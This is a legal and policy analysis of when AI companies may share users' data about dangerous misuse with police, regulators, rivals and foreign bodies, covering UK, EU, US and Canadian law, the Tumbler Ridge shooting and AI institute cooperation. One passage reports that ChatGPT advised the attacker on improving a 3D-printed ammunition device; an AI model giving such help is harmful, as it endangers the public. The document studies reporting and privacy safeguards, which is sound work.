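The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made some disclosures simpler under British law by adding a seventh legal ground, the recognised legitimate interest. According to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026), the provisions took effect on February 5, 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, published its final guidance on March 23.

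A company that uses this ground doesn't have to balance its interests against the user's, as A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest* explains. It only has to show that the disclosure is necessary for one of five purposes, which ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* describes. They could apply to the hospital case as follows:

| Condition | Possible use |
|---|---|
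| Crime | Giving account details to the police, or perhaps to a rival, to prevent an attack |
| National security, public security and defence | Reporting users who seem to work for a hostile state |
| Emergencies | Helping responders after an attack has shut down several hospitals |
| Safeguarding | Protecting a child or an adult at risk whom the conversations reveal |
| Response to a public body's request | Sending records that the AI Security Institute says it needs for its public task |

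The crime condition goes further than recital 50 because its wording doesn't limit recipients to authorities. A British company could therefore use it to give a rival an attacker's address, if the rival needs the address to prevent the crime. A planned attack on hospitals might be both a crime and a threat to public security. When purposes overlap like this, the ICO's *National security, public security and defence condition* tells companies to choose the condition that fits best overall.

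The last condition in the table applies only if the institute asks for the data and states in its request that it needs the data for a public task. A company that approaches the institute first needs another ground. The Act also narrowed the older public task ground so that the task must be the controller's own, which stops a company from relying directly on the institute's task. Public bodies can't use the new ground for their official work. They continue to rely on public task, as SCL's *ICO launches consultations on guidance for Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* notes.

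Companies must still tell people which condition they use, and people can still object, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest Basis*. British law treats information about alleged offences as criminal offence data, so a company that reports a suspect must also meet one of the extra conditions for such data. One of these covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A separate exemption lets a company withhold a notice that would be likely to prejudice the prevention of crime.

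The new ground will help most when a company has to decide within an hour and can't get legal advice. The objection is that Parliament has approved whole classes of disclosure in advance, without knowing whether a particular suspect is a criminal or a hired tester. The necessity requirement offers some protection, since a company with weak evidence will struggle to show that it had to name anyone. But it can't fully replace a balancing test, because sending an innocent person's details may still have looked necessary at the time. A company can rely on ordinary legitimate interests instead, and it would be sensible to do a short balancing test even when the law doesn't require one.

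British ministers can add purposes by regulation, after considering the effect on people's rights. They could therefore add the sharing of information about dangerous AI misuse as a purpose without a new Act.

### Explicit permission in EU law

The EU has no general equivalent of the British list, but it has given some industries explicit permission to share. NIS2, its 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers operators of important services such as hospitals and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the cybersecurity of financial firms. A 2024 regulation against money laundering covers banks and other firms that must check their customers.

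| | NIS2, Article 29 | DORA, Article 45 | Anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Organisations under the directive and, where relevant, others | Financial firms, within trusted communities | Firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and public authorities |
| What | Threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, techniques and details of attackers | Threat intelligence, warnings and attackers' techniques | Customers' identities and transactions, risk factors and suspicions |
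| Main safeguards | Arrangements that protect sensitive information, and notice to authorities | Rules of conduct on confidentiality, personal data and competition, and notice to authorities | Checks by supervisors before sharing starts, an impact assessment, records of each exchange, and the recipient's own assessment |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies through national laws | Has applied since January 2025 | Applies from July 10, 2027 |

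*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* includes Article 29, which closely matches the cybersecurity information an AI channel would carry. The article requires governments to ensure that organisations can exchange this information voluntarily to prevent, detect or recover from incidents. An AI company outside the directive may be able to join such an arrangement with hospitals. It can also report significant incidents, cyber threats and near misses to national response teams under Article 30, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces. A voluntary report can't impose extra obligations on the sender, but it doesn't protect anyone from a criminal investigation.

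But unlike the American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, NIS2 doesn't override privacy law. Article 2(14), in the official text from EUR-Lex (2022), requires participants to follow the GDPR when they use personal data, so a company still needs a legal ground. The directive makes legitimate interests easier to defend as that ground, because one of its recitals mentions it in connection with sharing arrangements and voluntary reports. DORA also leaves the GDPR in place.

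The anti-money-laundering regulation goes furthest because it names the kinds of customer data that firms may exchange, and it has the most detailed safeguards. Firms may share data only when strictly necessary for their legal duties, and only about customers who present a higher risk or whose risk the firms still have to establish. A bank can't close an account just because another bank sent a warning. It has to assess the information itself and, if it uses the warning in a decision to drop the customer, record where the warning came from. If software produced the information, people must have adequately supervised the process. These rules address the danger of repeated errors that BSR identified in Lantern.

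### Should the AI Act permit voluntary sharing?

The AI Act has no equivalent provision for account details that AI companies want to share with each other or with the AI Office. Its incident reports and information requests are legal obligations. For personal data, the Act leaves the GDPR in force and adds only specific permissions, such as one to use sensitive data to correct bias in some AI systems. A company that shares data voluntarily can use NIS2 for cybersecurity but must rely on legitimate interests for other dangers, such as a user who seems to be planning a biological attack.

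The best argument for a new permission is that the GDPR sometimes requires one. If a suspicion counts as data about an offence, a private company needs an authorising law before it may share it with a rival, and balancing the interests involved cannot replace that law. With a permission, small AI companies would also have the same legal answer as large ones that can afford specialist advice. Lawmakers could attach conditions that companies have little reason to adopt themselves, such as the rule that a recipient must make its own assessment before it closes an account.

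Opponents can reply that most useful warnings contain no personal data and need no permission. The EDPB has confirmed that legitimate interests may cover platforms' voluntary investigations of illegal content, which respondents to a public consultation welcomed (EDPB, 2026). Existing law is therefore more flexible than cautious lawyers sometimes assume, at least for detection. A permission might also do little to increase sharing. American companies had much broader protection in 2022, yet sharing through CISA's automated service collapsed that year.

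The more serious objection is that a person on the lists could be banned by every major AI company and find it hard to study or work. If the ban was a mistake, they might never learn which company made it. Unlike money laundering, "dangerous misuse of AI" has no legal definition and no long history of supervision, so a broad permission to share data could gradually extend to users who are merely difficult or who copy a model's answers for commercial reasons.

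A narrow permission seems justified despite this. Lawmakers could limit it to account identifiers, a short list of serious harms (such as attacks on hospitals and help with biological weapons), and channels that a data protection authority has checked. It should include the anti-money-laundering regulation's duty to assess each warning independently, and give banned users the right to have a person review the decision. Lawmakers don't yet know how well those safeguards work, because the banks' rules don't apply until July 2027. Banks will then have to keep records that could show how often a shared suspicion leads to a closed account, and supervisors could check a sample for mistakes before the EU extends the model to AI.

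## Sharing personal data under United States and Canadian law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so an American company has no single list of legal grounds for sharing personal data. What it may share depends on what kind of company it is, what the record contains and who will receive it. A hospital has to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA usually doesn't bind an AI company whose users paste patient records into a chat, unless the company handles those records on the hospital's behalf. Other statutes cover banks and schools.

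If an American AI company hosts the flagged accounts in the hospital case, the main federal limit on what it can share is probably a 1986 law that Congress wrote with services like e-mail in mind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides that limit for cyber threat indicators, but not for reports about a user who seems to be planning a shooting.

### The Stored Communications Act

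According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*, Congress passed the Stored Communications Act to address privacy risks created by the internet that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable government searches did not cover. The Act applies to companies that offer the public messaging, or remote storage and computing. They generally may not disclose the contents of users' messages to anyone. They also may not give the government account records, such as names, IP addresses and payment details, but may share these with private recipients.

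Both bans have exceptions, several of which Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* They fit the hospital case unevenly:

| Exception | What it allows | Does it fit the hospital case? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Telling a government body, if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay | Yes, once an attack endangers patients |
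| Protecting the provider | Disclosures needed to protect the company's own rights or property | Poorly, because the target is a hospital |
| Apparent crime | Giving the police messages that the company came across inadvertently | Doubtful, because the company was looking for misuse |
| Consent | Disclosures that the user agreed to | Only if the company described them clearly enough |

This leads to some odd results. A company could argue that it may show a rival the prompts of a customer copying its model, since the model is its property, but it would struggle to justify showing the prompts of someone attacking a hospital. Yet it could send the rival that person's e-mail address without any exception, even though the address identifies the person and the prompts may not.

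Removing names doesn't always avoid the ban on disclosing contents. The Act's definition of contents includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so a summary of what a user asked could count as contents. A description of the software flaw is safer to share, especially if the company's engineers have reproduced the flaw.

The Act also defines government bodies as American federal, state or local bodies, so it doesn't clearly allow a company to send a user's messages directly to the Canadian police in an emergency.

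### Does the Act cover chatbots?

It is unsettled whether the Act applies to AI chat services. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. Courts have treated website traffic as electronic communication for over 20 years, even though a website visitor, like a chatbot user, is communicating with a computer instead of a person. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. The federal government seems to agree that the Act applies, because a Homeland Security agent cited it when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template for e-mail warrants.

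However, a company could reasonably argue that the Act does not bar it from disclosing users' conversations. The Act protects messages held by a remote computing service only if the provider may access them solely for storage and processing. A company that trains its models on conversations arguably does not meet that condition. The company could also claim to be the intended recipient of the prompts, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

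On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Act as one reason to keep a user's conversations sealed in a lawsuit. The ruling was about court secrecy, and OpenAI had the burden of proof, so another court could still find that the Act covers chatbots. Until an appeals court decides, a cautious company should assume that the Act applies, because users can sue over disclosures that violate it.

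### Privacy promises and state law

The FTC can enforce a company's privacy promises even if no privacy statute covers the data, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. If a company's privacy policy says it shares conversations only with its service providers, sending prompts to a rival would probably be deceptive. Rewriting the policy afterwards is risky, since the FTC has long objected to companies applying weaker terms to data they collected under stronger ones. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first broken promise, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

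About 20 US states have general privacy laws, and most of these have exceptions for security work. Virginia's law, which many other states have copied, doesn't restrict a company's ability to prevent or respond to security incidents and illegal activity, or to report those responsible. The company's use of data must still be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. This exception covers much of what a company might want to share in the hospital case, and the company needs to do less analysis than under the GDPR.

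California's law lets consumers opt out of the "sale" of their data, and defines a sale to include disclosure in return for anything of value. If a channel gives warnings only to members that contribute data, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, a user could argue that each contribution is a sale. California's exceptions for security and for cooperating with law enforcement would help the contributing company, but the channel's agreement should still state that members exchange account details solely for security, and ban any other use.

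### Searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. An AI company can search its users' conversations without a warrant. It can also tell the police what it found if the statutes allow it. But if officials ask the company to look for something, or take part in the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search may then need a warrant, and a court could exclude the evidence if nobody obtained one.

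How much the police may read without a warrant also depends on what the company has already read. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open e-mail attachments that Google's software had matched to known child abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at those files. Other appeals courts have been more lenient. An AI company risks undermining a later prosecution if it forwards conversations that its software has flagged but no employee has read, which is a practical reason to have a person read them first.

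Courts have not settled how much protection chat logs deserve. Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, points to *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in e-mails stored by a provider. The same reasoning could cover prompts. In the hospital case, the company should be wary if an agency asks it to add a filter for particular users. It can ask for a warrant, or decide for its own reasons whether to add the filter and record those reasons.

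### Inside a federal agency's files

Once a federal agency has the data, the Privacy Act of 1974 may apply. The Act requires agencies to publish notices about their files on people, lets those people see and correct their records, and limits disclosure without their written consent. But it covers only a "system of records", meaning files from which an agency actually retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier.

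How an agency organises its files therefore affects how much of the Act applies. If staff at the American testing center (CAISSI) file jailbreak reports by technique and date, most of the Act won't apply to a user's name in one of them. If they build a table of suspicious accounts and look people up by e-mail address, most of it probably will apply. A company that must send identifiers should ask which published system they will go into.

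Even then, the Act leaves out many of the people an AI company might report. It protects only American citizens and permanent residents, though a later law gives citizens of some allied countries limited rights over law enforcement records. It doesn't cover state or local police, or a private company that receives the same data. Agencies can also disclose records for any "routine use" they have announced that is compatible with the original purpose. Police and intelligence agencies can exempt many files from access and correction. A foreign student whom the AI company wrongly reported might have no right under the Act to find out, so the limits in the company's agreement with the agency matter more.

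### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell users

American law mostly permits companies to warn the authorities in an emergency without requiring it, so each company sets its own threshold. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from six AI companies and compared what they disclosed about reporting users without a government request. The policies of the three largest developers differ considerably:

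| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason to report | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Preventing serious harm to a person or to property | Preventing harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public |
| Broader powers elsewhere | Protecting its own rights and property, and acting on violations of its terms | Reporting users to law enforcement at its "sole discretion" | The stated reason is already broad |
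| Who decides | Trained staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| Possible recipients | Law enforcement, other authorities and "industry peers" | Authorities, law enforcement and other third parties | Anyone "outside of Google" |
| Tells the user afterwards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI looks the most restrained, but only if its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy, and OpenAI doesn't say which does. The three researchers who scored the documents first assumed the broad privacy policy set the scope, and changed their reading only after agreeing that specific notices should prevail. This ambiguity could also interest the FTC, because a user who had read only the safety notice wouldn't expect OpenAI to report a risk to property.

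A company's public documents may also leave out some of its practices. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. Anthropic's policies don't mention that staff review a case before reporting it, though users would probably like to know.

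All three companies say they normally notify users when a government requests their data. OpenAI also requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives the police a user's conversations. Neither protection applies when a company decides to report someone voluntarily, so that decision needs its own careful rules.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

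In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees knew of the conversations, in which the user had over several days described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Radio Big Boy's *OpenAI Didn't Contact Police About Mass Shooter's Chatbot Conversations* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided not to because its threshold at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and reviewers had not found credible or imminent planning.

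OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The provincial government said that OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack, and that it asked for an RCMP contact the next day, the radio site Seek Your Sounds reported. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened another account after the ban, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

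OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's response in a letter to Canadian ministers on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so it could report someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have reported the account under these new criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. Some of this work had begun months before the letter, so OpenAI seems to have had doubts about its old threshold before the public knew about the case.

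Ministers had asked for the police contacts at a meeting they later called "disappointing", according to the news report *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. The province is now among those suing OpenAI for negligence.

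British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, which the company is challenging in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published findings on ChatGPT in May with three provincial regulators, but that investigation began in 2023 and did not concern the decision about the police. In November, Dufresne asked for limits on the information that authorities could obtain through a new kind of order in the government's "lawful access" bill (The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government's 'lawful access' bill* (2026)). Ministers may therefore press a company to report more while regulators try to limit what the police can obtain.

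### What Canadian law allows

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). It normally requires consent for disclosure, but several exceptions could cover a warning:

| Exception | Who may receive the data | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | A government institution | The company has reasonable grounds to believe that the data relate to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit |
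| National security | A government institution | The company suspects that the data relate to national security or defence |
| Investigation | Another organisation | The disclosure is reasonable for investigating a breach of an agreement or of Canadian law, and asking for consent would compromise the investigation |
| Emergency | Anyone who needs the data | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security, and the company informs the person concerned in writing without delay |

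PIPEDA would be fairly helpful in the hospital case. If the users had drafted a ransom note, the company could report them to the police under the offence exception. The investigation exception could cover sending one e-mail address to a rival, and it extends to breaches of an agreement, which might include a company's terms of service. European law has no equally direct permission for AI companies. The purpose must still be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate, so a company shouldn't circulate details of everyone who breaks a minor rule.

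It is harder to say whether PIPEDA would have allowed OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. OpenAI says its reviewers saw no credible plan, so it is difficult to claim reasonable grounds to believe that an offence was about to happen. The emergency exception doesn't mention an offence, but a worrying conversation with no sign of when anything might happen is not obviously an emergency. That exception would also have required OpenAI to tell a possible attacker promptly that it had reported her. British Columbia's own privacy law for businesses has an exception for compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety. This might have fitted better, though it also requires notice.

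A regulator or court that saw the full conversations might decide that OpenAI had enough evidence for one of these exceptions, but none of them requires a company to report anyone. The new criteria may also allow more reporting than the law does, since OpenAI now considers reporting a *potential* risk of violence, while PIPEDA's offence exception requires reasonable grounds to believe. If ministers want companies to report potential risks, they should ask Parliament to say so in PIPEDA and to set out what the police may do with the reports.

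### Should companies tell the police sooner?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that OpenAI's software and staff had already found the Tumbler Ridge account, and the failure was in deciding what to do next. People who plan attacks don't always tell a chatbot the date and the target, so a company that waits for both will miss some of them. Banning the account did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. The police may also have information that the company lacks, such as a gun licence or earlier calls to the same address, which could make an ambiguous conversation look much more serious.

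Critics of a lower threshold worry most about false alarms. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger, but so few attack anyone that even accurate screening would mostly flag harmless users. OpenAI has said that it avoids over-enforcement because a police visit can be distressing. A visit could also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Cheon and colleagues cite research warning that automated detection of suicide risk can lead to confrontations with the police and unnecessary hospitalisation. They also cite a study of American reports of online child abuse material, which found that the number and poor quality of reports burdened investigators. Too many weak warnings about violence could similarly cause investigators to miss a serious threat.

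Another objection to surveillance would remain even if the warnings were accurate. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some may stop asking for help if they think the police could read their words. The evidence for this effect is indirect. For example, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by US intelligence, but no one has shown that reports to the police change what people tell chatbots. The Florida case raises the related question of whether the state should punish someone for threatening words meant only for a machine.

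Cheon and colleagues propose a compromise. A company should normally report only an imminent threat of serious physical harm to an identifiable target, after a person has reviewed the conversation. It could make an exception if the user has made concrete preparations, even if they haven't named a date or a target. The company would suggest counselling to someone who writes in anger about wanting to kill people but has no means or plan. It could report someone who writes about having bought a gun for an attack, once a reviewer had confirmed that the intent seemed real. This is a better rule than lowering the threshold for all reports, because preparations are facts that a reviewer can look for and the police can check.

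The rule might not have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The magazine Mother Jones reported that she discussed an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, and that ChatGPT advised her on improving it. That could count as a concrete preparation. But if the conversation took place on the account that OpenAI failed to detect, no reviewer saw it, and only better detection of returning users would have helped.

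Companies could help settle this argument by publishing how many users they report to the police and how many of those reports the police consider unfounded. Without those figures, outsiders learn about attacks that companies failed to report, and occasionally about arrests, but not about the people whom the police visited for no good reason.

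## Sending information to foreign governments and partners

A warning about the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have had to cross a border, because an American company held the conversations and the police who might have acted on them were in Canada. Information about AI risks can reach another country by three routes. A company can send it to a foreign government, as the Irish subsidiary in the hospital case would if it wrote to CISA in Washington. One government can send it to another, for example when Britain's AI Security Institute tells the American testing center about a jailbreak. The recipient can also pass it on, perhaps to an agency the original sender would not have chosen.

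A notice without personal data avoids the transfer rules, though export controls may restrict a few kinds of technical detail.

### From a European company to a foreign government

Suppose the subsidiary wants to send CISA the e-mail addresses of the two accounts that share a payment card. Besides a legal ground for the disclosure, it needs a basis for sending the data out of Europe, which it should look for in this order:

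1. an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country, or certain organisations in it, protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's;
2. appropriate safeguards, such as a contract on terms the Commission has approved, or an agreement between public bodies;
3. an exception for a specific situation, under Article 49 of the GDPR.

An adequacy decision doesn't always cover a country's government. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020) gave the example of Japan, whose decision covered only private organisations. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, which leaves out the RCMP, and the American decision doesn't cover CISA. The decisions on Britain and South Korea include public bodies, so the subsidiary could send data to the British institute fairly easily.

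Safeguards are not much help either. The Commission's standard contract lets the people whose data is transferred enforce parts of it, and requires the recipient to accept supervision by a European data protection authority. A US federal agency is unlikely to agree to these terms, especially during an attack.

The remaining options are the exceptions. One permits transfers to protect people's lives, such as those of patients in danger, but only when the person the data describe is unable to consent. It therefore doesn't cover data about a hacker, who is able to consent even if unlikely to do so. Another exception permits a one-off transfer for a company's compelling legitimate interests, but the company must tell both the data protection authority and the user.

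The exception for important reasons of public interest fits best. The interest must be recognised in EU law or the law of the company's own country, not just in foreign law, according to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Guidance on Derogations for International Data Transfers*. The subsidiary therefore can't rely on America's interest in catching hackers. It could rely on Europe's interest in protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, which NIS2 recognises, especially if European hospitals use the same program. The EDPB interprets the exceptions narrowly and expects companies to use them mainly for occasional transfers, so they can't support a permanent feed of account details to the US government.

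British law is similar. According to the ICO's *What are the exceptions?*, UK law must recognise the public interest, and a treaty counts only if Britain has passed a law to give effect to it. The UK GDPR chapter *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* also lets ministers specify by regulation which transfers count as necessary for important public interests. They could use this power to cover urgent warnings about AI misuse.

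The closest British precedent comes from finance. Some British companies must file documents containing personal data with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC asked whether they could do so lawfully. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reports that the ICO told companies to try safeguards first. If those were impossible, they could use the public interest exception, as long as the transfers were not large-scale or systematic. An AI company could make a similar but weaker argument for sending a voluntary warning, because nobody requires it to send one.

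### When a foreign authority asks for data

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. The usual example is a mutual legal assistance treaty, which governments use to obtain evidence from each other.

According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a company may answer a foreign authority's request if it can find both a legal ground and a basis for the transfer elsewhere in the GDPR. The request doesn't provide either by itself. The guidelines cover any official request, whatever the authority calls it and even if the company could refuse without penalty. If the American center wrote to the Irish subsidiary asking for a few user logs, Article 48 would apply. It wouldn't apply if the subsidiary volunteered the logs, but the subsidiary would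 still need a legal ground and a basis for the transfer.

The company's next step depends on the agreement between the governments. If the agreement allows direct requests to companies, it may legally require the company to answer. If it provides only for cooperation between authorities, the company should generally refer the foreign agency to its own national authority. The EDPB thinks that, without any agreement, legitimate interests might justify disclosure "in exceptional circumstances".

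An American agency might avoid Article 48 by asking the parent company in California for the records, which the parent would then request from its Dublin subsidiary. The guidelines treat sending the records from Dublin to California as an ordinary transfer, so the subsidiary still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR.

The safest way to share account details is usually to give them to the Irish police or Ireland's national cybersecurity team. Sending data to them isn't a transfer, and they have their own arrangements for working with American counterparts. But this can be slow, and the company loses control over what happens next. If an attack were about to shut down an American hospital, the subsidiary could reasonably send CISA one address under the public interest exception and record why it couldn't wait.

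### What the EU–US Data Privacy Framework covers

The EU's adequacy decision on the United States rests on the Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) limits the framework to American organisations that certify each year that they follow a set of privacy principles and are subject to the enforcement powers of the FTC or the Department of Transportation. A federal agency such as CISA can't certify. Banks and many non-profits can't either, because the FTC generally has no authority over them, so the framework may not cover a university or an industry association that runs a clearinghouse.

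A rival AI company can certify, and so can the subsidiary's own parent. But the framework's rules on passing data to third parties make it difficult for a certified parent to forward the subsidiary's addresses to CISA. The parent would need a contract that limits CISA to specified purposes and requires the same level of protection. The principles allow for public interest, law enforcement and national security requirements, but a voluntary warning isn't obviously a requirement. A subsidiary that knows its parent will forward the data should also expect a European regulator to treat CISA as the real recipient.

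The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance practices, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, wants the courts to annul the current framework. He argues that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance isn't independent, and that intelligence agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on September 3, 2025. Latombe appealed on October 31, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*.

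The appeal was still pending on November 19, 2026, when Duball (2026) reported more than 3,700 participating organisations in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. By then the framework also faced a problem from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court had upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause in June. In its decision on the framework, the Commission had described the FTC as independent and said that a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Max Schrems, the campaigner whose cases brought down both of its predecessors, was preparing another challenge.

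American and European officials told a conference in November that the ruling had no practical effect on the framework, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. They are defending their own agreement, but the FTC does still have its enforcement powers. It is less clear whether Europeans can trust an enforcer whose leaders the president can dismiss, particularly when the data would interest the US government.

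The framework is in force, so members of a sharing channel can use it for now. They should also sign the Commission's standard contract in case the Court strikes down the framework. The contract isn't a complete substitute, because if Latombe wins on the grounds of American surveillance, companies that rely on the contract will have to explain why the same surveillance doesn't undermine the contract too.

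### The American limit on bulk data

American law has few general restrictions on sending personal data abroad, but a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts sales and some other dealings that give "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive data. At that time, these countries were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to companies owned by these countries or their residents, and to many people who work for them.

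The rule covers bulk data, defined by the number of Americans affected within a year. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers such as names linked to e-mail addresses. The details of a few flagged accounts are therefore far below the threshold, although data about certain government locations and employees have no minimum. A log containing patient records that hackers stole from a large hospital might exceed the threshold for health records, even with the names removed, because the rule also covers de-identified data.

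A free warning to a foreign government probably isn't one of the commercial dealings that the rule covers. As with California's law on selling data, the rule is more likely to apply if members must contribute data to receive warnings. The rule also requires American companies that sell such data to other foreign buyers to forbid resale to countries of concern. A channel should similarly forbid passing on patient or account data, even if no one pays for it.

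### Agreements between governments

Governments can send personal data abroad under an adequacy decision that covers public bodies. Without one, the GDPR allows a binding agreement or a less formal administrative arrangement approved by a data protection authority. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, either should name the purposes and the kinds of data, set a maximum time for keeping the data, and give people a way to complain to an independent body. If the recipient can no longer keep its commitments, it must tell the sender, and the sender must be able to stop the transfers.

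These guidelines don't cover transfers for public security, defence or state security, or transfers by police forces to investigate crimes, so they may not apply to some of the most serious AI cases. They also don't cover a company's disclosure to a government, so an agreement between the Irish and US governments wouldn't automatically help the subsidiary.

The EU AI Office follows a parallel set of transfer rules for EU institutions and must also keep companies' secrets. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities that have signed confidentiality arrangements. The British and American institutes probably don't qualify because they aren't regulators.

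### The international network of AI institutes

The main forum for exchanges between government AI bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego, after which Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy were part of the group announced in Seoul in 2024 but are not members in their own right.

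The members have mostly cooperated on methods. They have run three joint tests:

| Date | Subject | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | How differences in method change a model's scores | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and United Kingdom |
| Published July 2025 | AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan |

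In the first test, the three institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks in mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how their experts met weekly and wrote down choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so members could discuss how those choices affected the results. This groundwork is useful because a warning from one institute may mean little to another if they measure a dangerous ability differently.

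But anyone could download that model and those benchmarks, so the exercise didn't test whether members would trust each other with confidential information. The United States also isn't listed as a participant in the two later tests, although many of the leading AI companies are American. NAAIMES (2026) published a best practice document for outside evaluators in July, which is again about how to test models.

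The network doesn't seem to have published detailed rules on sharing sensitive findings. When it was founded, members agreed to share research, technical tools, domestic evaluation results and ways of interpreting tests "as appropriate". That leaves each institute to decide what is appropriate, and a company that gives a model to one can't tell from the phrase who will see the results.

### Thurnherr's proposal

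Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to make that decision more systematic. The paper concentrates on the British and American institutes because both have leading AI companies in their jurisdictions. If a piece of information would be useful to the network, an institute asks whether it is sensitive company property, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks if it leaked. Two clear noes mean that the institute should share it. A clear yes to either means that it shouldn't, except perhaps with a trusted ally. Otherwise the institute decides case by case. Thurnherr sorts common kinds of information accordingly:

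| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public |
| Withhold from the network | Test results or access before a model's release, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other trade secrets |

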